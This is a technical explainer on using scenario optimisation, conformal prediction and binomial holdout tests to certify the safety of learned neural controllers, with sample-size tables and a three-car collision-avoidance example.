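# Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction for verifying learned controllers: sample sizes and conservatism

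## Learned controllers and guarantees with two probabilities

Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction are statistical methods that use a finite number of random trials to bound how often a system will fail. Scenario optimisation comes from control engineering. An engineer solves a design problem against randomly drawn cases, and a theorem then bounds the chance that the design will fail on a new case. Conformal prediction comes from statistics and machine learning, where people mostly use it to attach error margins to a model's predictions. Researchers have recently used both methods to check learned controllers, which nobody can verify by reading them.

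A controller is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For a car on an open plane, the state might be its position and heading, and the action a rate of turn. In a learned controller, the rule is usually a neural network whose parameters come from training. The controller works in closed loop. It receives the current state and outputs an action u, the action changes the state according to the vehicle's dynamics, ẋ = f(x, u), and the new state goes back into the controller. A mistake at one moment alters every state that follows, so the network's output at a single state is little help in predicting whether the car will hit something five seconds later. The practical alternative is to run the controller. Each run, simulated or real, is called a rollout, and goes from a sampled starting state x to a fixed final time T.

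Each rollout needs a score. Let l(x) be a signed distance to the unsafe states, positive outside them and zero or negative inside. The cost of a rollout, J(x), is the smallest value that l takes at any moment of the run. If J(x) is positive the run was safe throughout, and its size is the narrowest clearance along the way. If J(x) is zero or negative, the system entered the unsafe set at some point, and it makes no difference how well the rest of the run went. ("Cost" is an unlucky word for a quantity that one wants to be large, but it is the usual one in this literature.)

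### Three vehicles, nine dimensions

The running example in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) is three cars that must not collide. Each is a Dubins car, a textbook vehicle model that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by its turn rate. Each car's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, so the joint state x has nine dimensions. The speed is 0.6 metres per second, the turn rate can reach 1.1 radians per second in either direction, and a collision occurs when any two cars come within 0.25 metres of each other. The function l(x) is the smallest of the three pairwise distances, minus 0.25. At the maximum turn rate, a car moves in a circle of radius 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55 metres, which is more than twice the collision distance. Two cars can therefore be well over 0.25 metres apart and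 still be unable to avoid a collision by steering.

Checking each of the three pairs of cars separately can miss collisions. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) studies an adversarial version of the problem, in which one car chases the other two. From some starting positions that the pairwise analysis marks as safe, the pursuer can force a collision, because the manoeuvre that saves one evader from the pursuer puts it in the path of the other evader. In Lin and Bansal's version, one controller steers all three cars and none is hostile, but the manoeuvres must still avoid collisions between all three pairs at once.

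The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, whatever the controller does. It is called "backward" because one computes it by starting from the collisions and working back in time. States outside the tube are safe in principle, since at least one sequence of steering commands avoids a collision up to time T. If the system also faces a disturbance, such as wind or an opponent, the tube contains the states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a collision.

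A value function defines the tube. For a state x at time t, V(x, t) is the best cost that any control can achieve from there to the end of the run. The tube is the set of states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0. Dynamic programming gives an equation for V:

min { ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ ∇V · f(x, u), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

At the final time T, V equals the current clearance l(x), because no run remains. Going backward from T, the first term in the braces gives each state the value of the best state that the controls can reach next. The second term keeps V from exceeding l(x), because the smallest clearance over a run cannot be larger than the clearance now. The same equation yields a controller that picks, at every moment, the action that raises V fastest. For the three cars, this means turning each one as hard as possible, left or right, depending on the sign of the derivative of V with respect to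 that car's heading.

### Why nobody computes the tube exactly

The classical method for solving the equation is to lay a grid over the state space and compute V at every grid point. Bansal and Tomlin's reference solution for a three-dimensional problem used 101 points along each axis, about a million in all. The same spacing in nine dimensions requires 101⁹ points, about 10¹⁸. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit of these methods at about five dimensions. Attempts at seven have used very coarse grids, and the numerical errors build up quickly.

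Faster hardware has changed what is possible below that limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that computes a four-dimensional tube in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, using 31 points per axis, or about a million cells. That is fast enough to recompute the tube while a robot is moving. But adding five dimensions at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 31⁵, almost 29 million, and storing one single-precision number per cell would take about 100 terabytes. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth in other methods that divide the state space into finitely many cells and reason about each one.

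Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate Ṽ of the value. There is no table of correct values in nine dimensions to train on, so training uses the equation itself. It draws random states and times, measures how far the network's output and derivatives are from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the discrepancy. Another term in the loss penalises differences from the known values at time T, because otherwise a useless solution, such as a constant, could also satisfy the equation. Training starts at the final time and moves gradually backward. Because both the equation and the controller depend on the derivatives of V, the network uses sine functions instead of the simpler nonlinearities common in other networks, which gave errors about ten times as large.

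The effort then depends on how complicated V is and much less directly on the number of dimensions. Training took about 16 hours for a three-dimensional problem and about 20 hours for the nine-dimensional chase. On the three-dimensional problem, which has a reference solution, the learned tube misclassified 0.43% of the volume. That is encouraging, but the nine-dimensional problem has no reference solution for comparison, and Bansal and Tomlin expect the network to make prediction errors that prevent a theoretical guarantee.

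DeepReach learns both a claimed safe set, the states where Ṽ is above some threshold, and a controller that steers up the slope of Ṽ. Either can be wrong. The network may mark a state as safe when no controller could avoid failure from it, or the learned controller may crash from a state that another controller could survive. A rollout catches both errors, because V(x, 0) is the best value any controller could achieve from x, so J(x) can never exceed it. Rollouts therefore fail from every state in the claimed safe set that really lies in the tube, and also from the states where only the controller is at fault.

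Other work uses a certificate function, a function of the state whose behaviour along trajectories proves a property without the need to compute those trajectories. A barrier certificate proves safety because it does not increase along trajectories and one of its levels separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. A Lyapunov function proves stability because it decreases along trajectories towards an equilibrium. A neural network can represent these functions too, but the same problem arises because the inequalities must hold at every state and training tests them only at some.

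### The form of the guarantee

What remains is sampling. Fix the controller and the claimed safe set, draw N starting states at random from that set, and roll each one out. The guarantee that scenario optimisation and conformal prediction can both deliver has this form: with probability at least 1−β over the samples, the violation probability is at most ε. Written out,

Pr over the N samples { Pr over a fresh x [ J(x) ≤ 0 ] ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β.

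Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) describe two layers of probability in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. They find the same two layers in the holdout method, which tests a finished design on fresh samples. The layers are easy to confuse, but they measure different things.

The inner probability, called the violation probability, is the chance that the next run fails when it begins from a new random starting state. For a given controller and safe set, it is a fixed but unknown number, and ε is an upper bound on it. In the three-car problem, only the starting state is random, so a given start either always leads to a collision or never does. If starting states are uniform over the safe set, the violation probability is therefore the fraction of the set's volume from which the controller crashes. Even when ε is small, there can be a small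 region from which the controller crashes every time.

The outer probability is over the random draw of starting states used in the test. Repeating the test would draw different states and might produce a different number of failures. Some draws are unrepresentative. For example, a controller that fails from one start in a hundred will still complete 100 random rollouts without a failure about 37% of the time. The confidence parameter β limits how often an unrepresentative draw makes the stated bound false. It is a property of the procedure. Once the samples are drawn, the bound on this particular controller is either true or false, and if it is false, β doesn't indicate how far the real failure rate lies above ε.

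In practice, people make β small enough to ignore. Lin and Bansal use 10⁻¹⁶, which is practical because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Nearly all of the risk that matters to a user therefore comes from ε.

Suppose that ε is 0.0001 and that the controller actually fails at that rate. A single run is safe with probability 0.9999, but the probability that 10,000 independent runs are all safe is 0.9999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% over the same number of runs would require a failure rate of about one in a million. The bound applies to a run of length T, and if T is a few seconds, one vehicle can complete 10,000 runs in about a day, although these runs are not independent because each begins where the last one ended.

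Both probabilities depend on the distribution from which the starting states are sampled. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify a learned policy for drone racing. They use one symbol for the probability over the collected samples and another for the probability over a new scenario, and they state that their guarantee holds with respect to the sampling distribution. If the test draws states uniformly but the vehicles in service spend most of their time in tight traffic, the failure rate in service may be well above ε even though the bound is correct.

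Control engineers have some reason to dislike guarantees with two layers of probability, since the traditional guarantee in their field is absolute as long as the model is right. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) concede that one can reasonably object to the two layers, both because they are hard to interpret and on grounds of soundness. They reply that such guarantees are generally recognised as the strongest available to someone who assumes almost nothing about the system. That seems right for a nine-dimensional neural controller, though it concerns what one can prove, not how much safety a given application needs.

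### What "conservative" can mean

Critics often call sampled guarantees, especially scenario-based ones, conservative. The word can mean at least three different things.

A conservative bound can lie far above the true failure rate. Lin and Bansal's earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), certified a safe set for the three cars at ε = 0.001. Lin and Bansal then sampled a million new states from that set and found a failure rate of about 0.000005, some 200 times lower than the bound. With only five failures the estimate is rough, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In such a case, the certificate understates how good the safe set and the controller are.

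"Conservative" can also mean that the certified safe set is smaller than it need be, so the vehicle has to avoid states it could handle. In the same paper, Lin and Bansal demonstrate this with a single car and a deliberately under-trained network. They first corrected the learned value function by a uniform amount, large enough to cover its worst errors. They then sorted the states into ten groups by predicted cost and corrected each group separately. At the same ε, the certified safe set grew by 35%. Smith and colleagues also consider their own globally certified safe set too small, and add a second sampling step during flight to recover safe states near its boundary.

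Finally, a method can be conservative because it adds a safety margin for states that nobody sampled. Suppose an engineer knows that J changes by at most 2 metres per unit of distance between starting states, and that every start lies within 0.05 of a sampled one. A sampled clearance of more than 0.1 metres then guarantees, with no probability attached, that every start within 0.05 of that sample is safe. With this margin, the engineer cannot certify the starts around a sample whose clearance is 0.08 metres, even if no car starting there ever touches another. Denser sampling shrinks the margin, but Dietrich and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. The same difficulty led people to replace grids with sampling.

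## How many test runs a fixed controller needs

The holdout method is simplest to analyse when the controller and the claimed safe set are both finished before anyone draws a test sample. The test samples then have no influence on the design, so N independent rollouts each fail with the same unknown probability q, called the violation probability.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test certifies the controller at level ε if all N runs are safe, and otherwise certifies nothing. It goes wrong only when q is really above ε and all the runs happen to be safe anyway. The chance of N safe runs in a row is (1 − q)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ whenever q exceeds ε. The stated bound is therefore false with probability at most β as long as

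(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or equivalently N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Rounded up to whole runs, the rule gives these sample sizes:

| ε | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻⁹ | β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 132 | 197 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,062 | 3,666 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 13,809 | 20,713 | 36,823 |
| 0.0001 | 69,075 | 138,149 | 207,223 | 368,396 |

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so N is close to ln(1/β)/ε. Dividing ε by ten therefore multiplies the number of runs by ten, but reducing β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ only triples it, which is why Lin and Bansal's β of 10⁻¹⁶ is practical.

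The formula does not depend on the nine dimensions of the three-car problem or the size of the neural network. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, derive the same expression for black-box controllers whose dynamics include random noise of unknown distribution. They use a scenario program with a single decision variable to show that, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a fraction ε of new runs will score worse than the worst of N test runs. They checked the bound 360 times on three known distributions, with 5,000 samples each time, and it held every time. This is roughly the expected result, because even at the smallest ε they tried, 0.001, the bound should fail in at most 0.7% of repetitions.

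Several hundred thousand runs may be quick in simulation, but not on hardware. At one run a minute, day and night, 1,375 runs take 23 hours and 368,396 take more than eight months.

### Allowing for failures

A test that produces one failure in 1,375 runs is still informative, and the zero-failure rule throws that information away. To use it, let

Bin(k; N, q) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. This is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true rate is q. The upper bound on the failure rate is the largest q for which Bin(k; N, q) is still at least β. Any higher rate would make a result this good less likely than β, and the engineer rules it out. With k = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − q)ᴺ, and the zero-failure rule comes back.

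Dietrich and colleagues call this calculation binomial tail inversion. Statisticians know it as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It has no closed form for general k, but Bin(k; N, q) falls as q rises, so a computer can find the bound by bisection. At β = 10⁻⁶, one failure in 1,375 runs raises the bound from 1% to 1.21%. To certify ε = 0.01 despite that failure, the engineer would have had to plan for 1,661 runs. A test that allows ten failures needs 3,431 runs.

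The bound ε remains valid even though the engineer doesn't know k in advance and can compute ε only after the test. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) give a short proof in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. For a true rate q, let k* be the smallest count for which Bin(k*; N, q) ≥ β, which depends on q and N but not on the data. Because Bin falls as its last argument rises, the computed bound is at least q exactly when Bin(k; N, q) ≥ β, which happens exactly when k ≥ k*. The bound is therefore false only when k ≤ k* − 1, which has probability Bin(k* − 1; N, q). This probability is below β because k* is the smallest count to reach β. The argument works for every q, so the engineer can use the bound without knowing q or k*.

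Vincent and colleagues add that no non-randomised bound improves on this one. They also derive it from conformal prediction. Coppola and Mazo (2025) dispute that derivation in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, but they too count Clopper–Pearson among the valid methods for certifying safety.

Many people who want a quick sample size use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate k/N by no more than √(ln(1/β)/2N). Reducing this margin to 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶ takes 69,078 runs, fifty times as many as the zero-failure rule. At ε = 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 690 million runs and the zero-failure rule 138,149. Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the failure rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate near one half, where counts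 vary most. The binomial calculation needs fewer runs when failures are rare because it accounts for how little the counts then vary. For a controller that fails half the time, even the exact bound would need about 56,000 runs for an accuracy of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore reasonably tight for failure rates near one half, but safety engineers rarely deal with such rates.

Dietrich and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of scaling. With no failures, the bound is at most ln(1/β)/N and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With failures, their general expression is k/N plus a term that shrinks only with the square root of N. Neither form helps much when N is tiny. In one of their tests, of a set meant to contain the states a quadrotor can reach, 100 test samples at β = 10⁻⁹ gave ε = 0.187 and ten samples gave 0.874. Both are the values that the zero-failure formula returns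 for a clean test, so the set may have been excellent, but the samples were too few to show it. (Whether to spend samples on such a test or on the design itself is a separate matter, which turns on how holdout and scenario bounds compare in experiments.)

### Why fewer clean runs cannot be enough

No method can certify ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶ after 500 clean runs without information about the system beyond the runs themselves. Suppose a method issues the certificate whenever all N runs are clean, and the controller's failure rate q is just above ε. The certificate is then false, and the method issues it with probability at least (1 − q)ᴺ. Keeping the probability of a false certificate to at most β requires (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ β for every q above ε, however close, which implies (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. With 500 runs, the left side is 0.0066, several thousand times larger than β.

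Measuring how safe the runs were, and not only whether they were safe, makes no difference here. For any controller that never fails, there could be another that fails with probability q and otherwise produces the same spread of clearances. When a test has no failures, the data from the two controllers have the same distribution. The engineer therefore can't tell them apart by their clearances, however large, without a further assumption, such as that clearance changes slowly from one starting state to the next.

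The argument does not apply to randomised methods. After 500 clean runs, a method could certify the controller at random, with a probability of about 1 in 6,600, which would keep the overall chance of a false certificate below 10⁻⁶. But two engineers with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, and almost every good controller would go uncertified.

### The chance that a good controller passes

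The zero-failure test protects the public from bad controllers, but it also often rejects good ones. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.005, half of the permitted 0.01, completes 1,375 runs without a failure with probability 0.995¹³⁷⁵, or about 0.1%. To pass even half the time, a controller needs a failure rate of about 0.0005, one-twentieth of the permitted rate. The bound is therefore conservative, because a controller that passes usually has a true failure rate far below ε.

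A longer test that allows some failures solves this problem. For the certificate to be sound, N and k must satisfy Bin(k; N, 0.01) ≤ 10⁻⁶. For a controller with failure rate 0.005 to pass 90% of the time, they must also satisfy Bin(k; N, 0.005) ≥ 0.9. A test of 11,500 runs that allows up to 67 failures meets both conditions. At a failure rate of 0.01, the expected number of failures is 115, and the chance of 67 or fewer is about 8 in 10 million. Allowing 68 would raise that chance above 10⁻⁶. At a rate of 0.005, the expected number is 57.5, and the chance of 67 or fewer is about 90%.

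Each test in the table certifies ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at true rate 0.005 | Chance of passing at true rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 0 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1,661 | 1 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 3,431 | 10 | 4.5% | 99.9% |
| 11,500 | 67 | 90% | almost 100% |

The right-hand column shows that a controller whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit fails the zero-failure test three times out of four, but almost always passes the test with two and a half times as many runs. In the longest test, this controller would typically fail about 12 runs, and tail inversion would then give a bound near 0.0033, which is much closer to the true rate than 0.01 is. A controller that barely meets the limit needs far more runs. If its true rate is 0.009, a test that passes it 90% of the time needs roughly 350,000 runs, because the test has to distinguish 0.009 from 0.01.

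Vincent and colleagues plot such passing probabilities for a much laxer requirement, a failure rate of at most 0.3 with β = 0.2. At ten runs, the binomial rule allows one failure, and a policy (the usual word for a controller in robot learning) with a true failure rate of 0.15 passes only 54% of the time. At 100 runs, the same policy passes more than 99% of the time. They checked the ten-run curve on a simulated four-legged robot with 20 randomly generated policies, repeating the test 1,000 times for each. The observed passing rates closely matched the predicted ones.

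### Several candidates, one certificate

Engineers usually test several controllers and deploy the one with the best result, which is partly luck. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical policies, each with its own fresh test. Choosing the policy with the lowest bound doesn't yield a better policy, and because that bound is the lowest of 100 random draws, it is more likely to be false than any single bound chosen in advance. If each bound holds with probability 1 − β, the chosen one is guaranteed to hold only with probability (1 − β)ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates. Computing each bound at the stricter confidence parameter 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m) restores the guarantee to 1 − β.

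They tested this on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg whose mass and friction were uncertain, with 30 runs per plan and β = 0.2. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, as β = 0.2 requires, but the uncorrected bound did not. At the values of β that people use for safety, the correction adds relatively few runs. With 100 candidates and β = 10⁻⁶ overall, each candidate needs 1,833 clean runs to certify ε = 0.01, a third more than the 1,375 for a single controller.

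A mismatch between simulator and reality increases the number of runs needed. If the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one by up to *a*, Vincent and colleagues add *a* to the bound. To certify a real rate of 0.01 with *a* = 0.005, the engineer therefore has to certify a rate of 0.005 in simulation, which takes 2,757 runs without a failure. The engineer also has to know *a*, which Vincent and colleagues admit may be hard.

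### Small budgets and early stopping

Hardware tests of robots use far fewer trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give 10 to 60 as the usual number for robot manipulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, using a two-sided 95% interval. This is compatible with failing one attempt in six. At the β = 10⁻⁶ used in the earlier examples, 50 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 24% on the failure rate. The survey also warns that trials on one robot may be correlated, for instance because they share a setup or an operator, in which case the binomial formula overstates the amount of independent evidence.

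With budgets like these, researchers mostly compare two policies instead of certifying one at a small ε. Comparison also takes many trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 0.6 from 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Watching the results come in and stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing invalidates the guarantee. An engineer who reruns a test with β = 0.05 from scratch each time the controller fails, up to ten times, can pass an inadequate controller with probability 40%.

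Sequential tests allow early stopping by limiting in advance the total probability of error across all the points at which testing could stop. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) fix a maximum number of trials and divide the permitted error probability equally among them. Before any trial takes place, they compute which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point. In simulation their test, called STEP, kept false positives below the 5% limit, while a standard fixed-size test repeated after every trial exceeded it. On a towel-folding task, where the two policies had success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 trials each, STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials per policy to find the difference. With success rates of 59% and 68%, neither STEP nor the sequential methods it was compared with reached a verdict after 100 trials per policy.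 STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

N-SCORE, a 2026 test by Snyder and colleagues, handles partial credit as well as success and failure. It keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the product by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen from earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. On existing evaluation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies, where the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of policies.

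The method these tests use to compare policies can also test one controller against a fixed ε. To test whether the failure rate is below 0.01, the engineer starts a total at 1, multiplies it by 0.995/0.99 after each safe run and by 0.005/0.01 after each failure, and certifies the controller if the total reaches a million. If the true rate is 0.01 or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 10⁻⁶ no matter when the engineer stops. Certification takes 2,743 safe runs, plus about 138 more for each failure.

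A controller with a true rate of 0.001 earns its certificate after about 3,200 runs on average. One with a rate of 0.005 needs about 8,900 on average, compared with a fixed 11,500, and will eventually pass if testing continues long enough. The drawback of this flexibility is that a controller with a clean record needs twice the minimum of 1,375 runs. Controllers that only just meet the requirement also do worse, because the multipliers above suit a rate near 0.005. If the true rate is above about 0.0072, the total tends to shrink, and the controller will most likely never receive a certificate even if it meets the requirement.

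## How many samples are needed when the data also shape the design

The holdout method needs a finished design. Suppose instead that an engineer tunes a controller until it handles all 1,375 starting states in a sample. The zero-failure rule no longer applies, because the engineer used those same states to eliminate the failures. The engineer can test the controller on 1,375 fresh states, or use a theorem from scenario optimisation that accounts for the samples' influence on the design. These theorems require more samples when the samples could have influenced the design more.

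### Scenario programs and support constraints

A scenario program is an optimisation problem with one constraint for each random sample. The engineer chooses d decision variables to minimise a cost while satisfying the constraints from all N samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give the example of finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The three decision variables are the slope and height of the strip's centre line and the strip's half-width. Each point adds the constraint that the strip must contain it. The violation probability is the chance that a new point from the same distribution falls outside the strip.

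Only three of the 1,650 points determine the strip. They lie on its edges, and deleting any other point leaves the strip unchanged. A sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, so this program has three.

A convex program with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. (A constraint is convex if, whenever two designs meet it, every design on the straight line between them does too.) This follows from Helly's theorem: if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. Each of the N samples allows a set of designs, and we add one more set, containing every design with a lower objective value than the optimum. No design lies in all N + 1 sets, because it would meet every constraint and improve on the optimum. Some d + 1 of the sets therefore have no common point. The set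 of better designs must be one of them, because the sets that come from samples all contain the optimum. The other d sets therefore exclude every better design by themselves, so deleting any other constraint leaves the solution unchanged.

### The dimension-dependent bound

For a convex program with a unique solution, Campi and Garatti prove that the violation probability of the solution is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β over the samples, whenever

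Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is Bin(d − 1; N, ε), the same binomial tail that the holdout method uses. A scenario program with d decision variables therefore needs exactly as many samples as a holdout test that allows d − 1 failures. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the smallest sufficient sample sizes are:

| Decision variables d | Samples N | Samples per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
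| 10 | 3,260 | 326 |
| 100 | 15,464 | 155 |
| 10,000 | 1,048,014 | 105 |

With one variable, the bound reduces to the zero-failure rule. With many, N approaches d/ε and the confidence parameter β hardly matters. In the last row, β accounts for only about 48,000 of the million samples. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti's theorem requires 2,942 samples, while the previous bound required 8,675.

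The proof is short for fully supported problems, those in which exactly d of the samples are support constraints with probability one. Draw m samples, where m is at least d. Some group of d samples supports the solution, and because the samples are interchangeable, each of the C(m, d) possible groups is equally likely to be the one. The first d samples form the supporting group exactly when the design built from them alone already satisfies the other m − d. If that design has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Averaging over v gives

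C(m, d) · E[(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations determine every moment of 1 − v and hence its whole distribution, which is Pr(v ≤ α) = αᵈ for every fully supported problem. Now take N samples. For the solution to have a violation probability above ε, some group of d samples must produce a design with v > ε, and the other N − d samples must all happen to satisfy it. The probability of this is

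C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · d αᵈ⁻¹ dα, with α running from ε to 1,

and repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum. The distribution of the samples drops out along the way, which is why the engineer needn't know it.

Problems with fewer support constraints are harder to handle. Campi and Garatti centre a ball on the solution and enlarge it until it touches d constraints. A new sample is at least as likely to cut into the ball as to exclude the solution, so a bound for the ball also holds for the solution. When constraints coincide in special ways, they shift every constraint slightly at random and then let the shifts shrink to zero.

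### When the bound is exact and when it is loose

For a fully supported problem, the binomial sum is the exact probability that the violation probability exceeds ε. The strip problem is fully supported, so with 1,650 points the chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is about 10⁻⁵, and no tighter bound is possible. Finding the smallest disk around the same points also involves three decision variables (two for the centre and one for the radius), but two points can determine the disk if the line between them is a diameter. The binomial sum is therefore only an upper bound for the disk, and the true probability is somewhat lower.

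An averaging argument shows how far the certified bound can exceed the true violation probability. A new sample violates the solution exactly when it would be a support constraint in the program with N + 1 samples. Because all N + 1 samples are interchangeable, the average violation probability equals the average number of support constraints divided by N + 1. Suppose a program has 100 decision variables but typically only three support constraints. With 15,464 samples, the theorem certifies a bound of 0.01, while the true violation probability averages about 0.0002, roughly fifty times less. Such gaps between the bound and the true rate are one reason people call scenario certificates conservative.

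For problems whose constraints have certain structural properties, Grammatico (2016) derives upper bounds smaller than d on the number of support constraints. Such a bound can replace d in the formula, which reduces the number of samples needed. With fewer sampled constraints, the program is quicker to solve and has a lower optimal value.

### Why a neural network does not fit

A network for the three-car problem with ten inputs (nine state coordinates and time), three hidden layers of 512 units and one output has 531,457 weights and biases. If each were a decision variable, the theorem would require about 53.5 million samples to certify ε = 0.01 and more than five billion to certify ε = 0.0001. A holdout test of the finished network requires 1,375 and 138,149 samples, respectively.

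The theorem does not apply to a network, even with billions of samples, because a network's output is not a convex function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that both steer well can produce one that steers badly. Without convexity, Helly's theorem no longer limits the number of support constraints to d. For example, suppose the only decision variable is a number that must be zero or above, and the task is to find the smallest value the samples allow. If three samples forbid the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the answer is 3. Removing any one of the samples allows a smaller answer, so all three are support constraints even though d = 1. With more intervals, there could be thousands of support constraints.

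The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it concerns the optimal solution of the program, and training by gradient descent may stop at weights that are not optimal.

### Training the network first and optimising its last layer

One remedy is to fix most of the weights by ordinary training and treat only a few as decision variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural certificate V, a function meant to prove that a randomly disturbed system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe region. V must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting set, at least some number c on the unsafe region, and decreasing on average along trajectories until they reach the goal. Since V starts at or below 1 and tends to fall, it reaches c with probability at most 1/c. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at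 least 1 − 1/c, so the aim is to make c as large as possible.

They first train the certificate network, and the controller too if there isn't one yet, by any convenient method. They then freeze everything except the certificate network's last layer. That layer outputs V(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ φⱼ(x), a weighted sum of features φⱼ computed by the frozen layers. V and its average rate of change along trajectories are both linear in the weights θⱼ, so all four conditions become linear inequalities in θ and c at each sampled state. Maximising c is therefore a linear program, which is convex. This program needs newly sampled states, because the theorem assumes that the features are fixed before sampling starts.

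The largest test is a ten-dimensional random process with 64 units in the last hidden layer. Counting the bias and c, the linear program has 66 decision variables, out of several thousand parameters. With 100,000 samples and a confidence parameter β = 10⁻⁹, it took 9.5 seconds and gave ε = 0.0013. With a million samples, it took 94 seconds and gave ε = 0.00013. These values match the binomial sum. The paper's simplified formula, N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + d)/ε, would give a looser 0.0017 for the smaller sample. The second stage was needed in every case study, because at least one sampled state broke a condition when Kong and colleagues kept the pre-trained weights and optimised c alone.

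They also developed a method that divides the state space into cells and proves the conditions in each cell. It took almost 32 hours in five dimensions, compared with 2.8 seconds for the linear program on 100,000 samples. They did not run the cell-based method in ten dimensions.

The faster method proves less, though. Each sample checks inequalities at a single state, without a rollout, so ε bounds the share of states at which the certificate breaks one of its conditions, not the chance that the system fails. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the figure 1 − 1/c, which was above 0.9999 in the ten-dimensional test, follows only if the conditions also hold in the small exceptional region. A trajectory that starts where the conditions hold can still pass through that region.

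The sampling distribution also matters. In ten dimensions, the starting set fills about one part in 10¹³ of the state space, so uniform sampling would almost never test it. Kong and colleagues deliberately draw a tenth of their samples from this set. With ε = 0.00013, at most 0.13% of the starting set can then lie in the exceptional region.

The approach suits certificates better than controllers. The conditions on V are linear in its last-layer weights only while the controller is fixed. If the controller's weights were also decision variables, they would multiply the weights of V, and the program would no longer be convex. The problem is worse for a rollout, because the same controller weights act on the state at every step. In this benchmark, only a two-dimensional pendulum had a neural controller, and the other systems used a simple linear one.

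### Counting support constraints after solving

The dimension-dependent bound assumes the worst about the number of support constraints before anyone has solved the program. The wait-and-judge approach solves the program, counts the support constraints and only then computes ε. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, restate the current form of the bound. If the count is s, let t be the solution between 0 and 1 of

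(β/N) Σₘ₌ₛᴺ⁻¹ C(m, s) tᵐ⁻ˢ = C(N, s) tᴺ⁻ˢ.

With probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability is then at most ε(s) = 1 − t, a bound whose formula does not include the number of decision variables.

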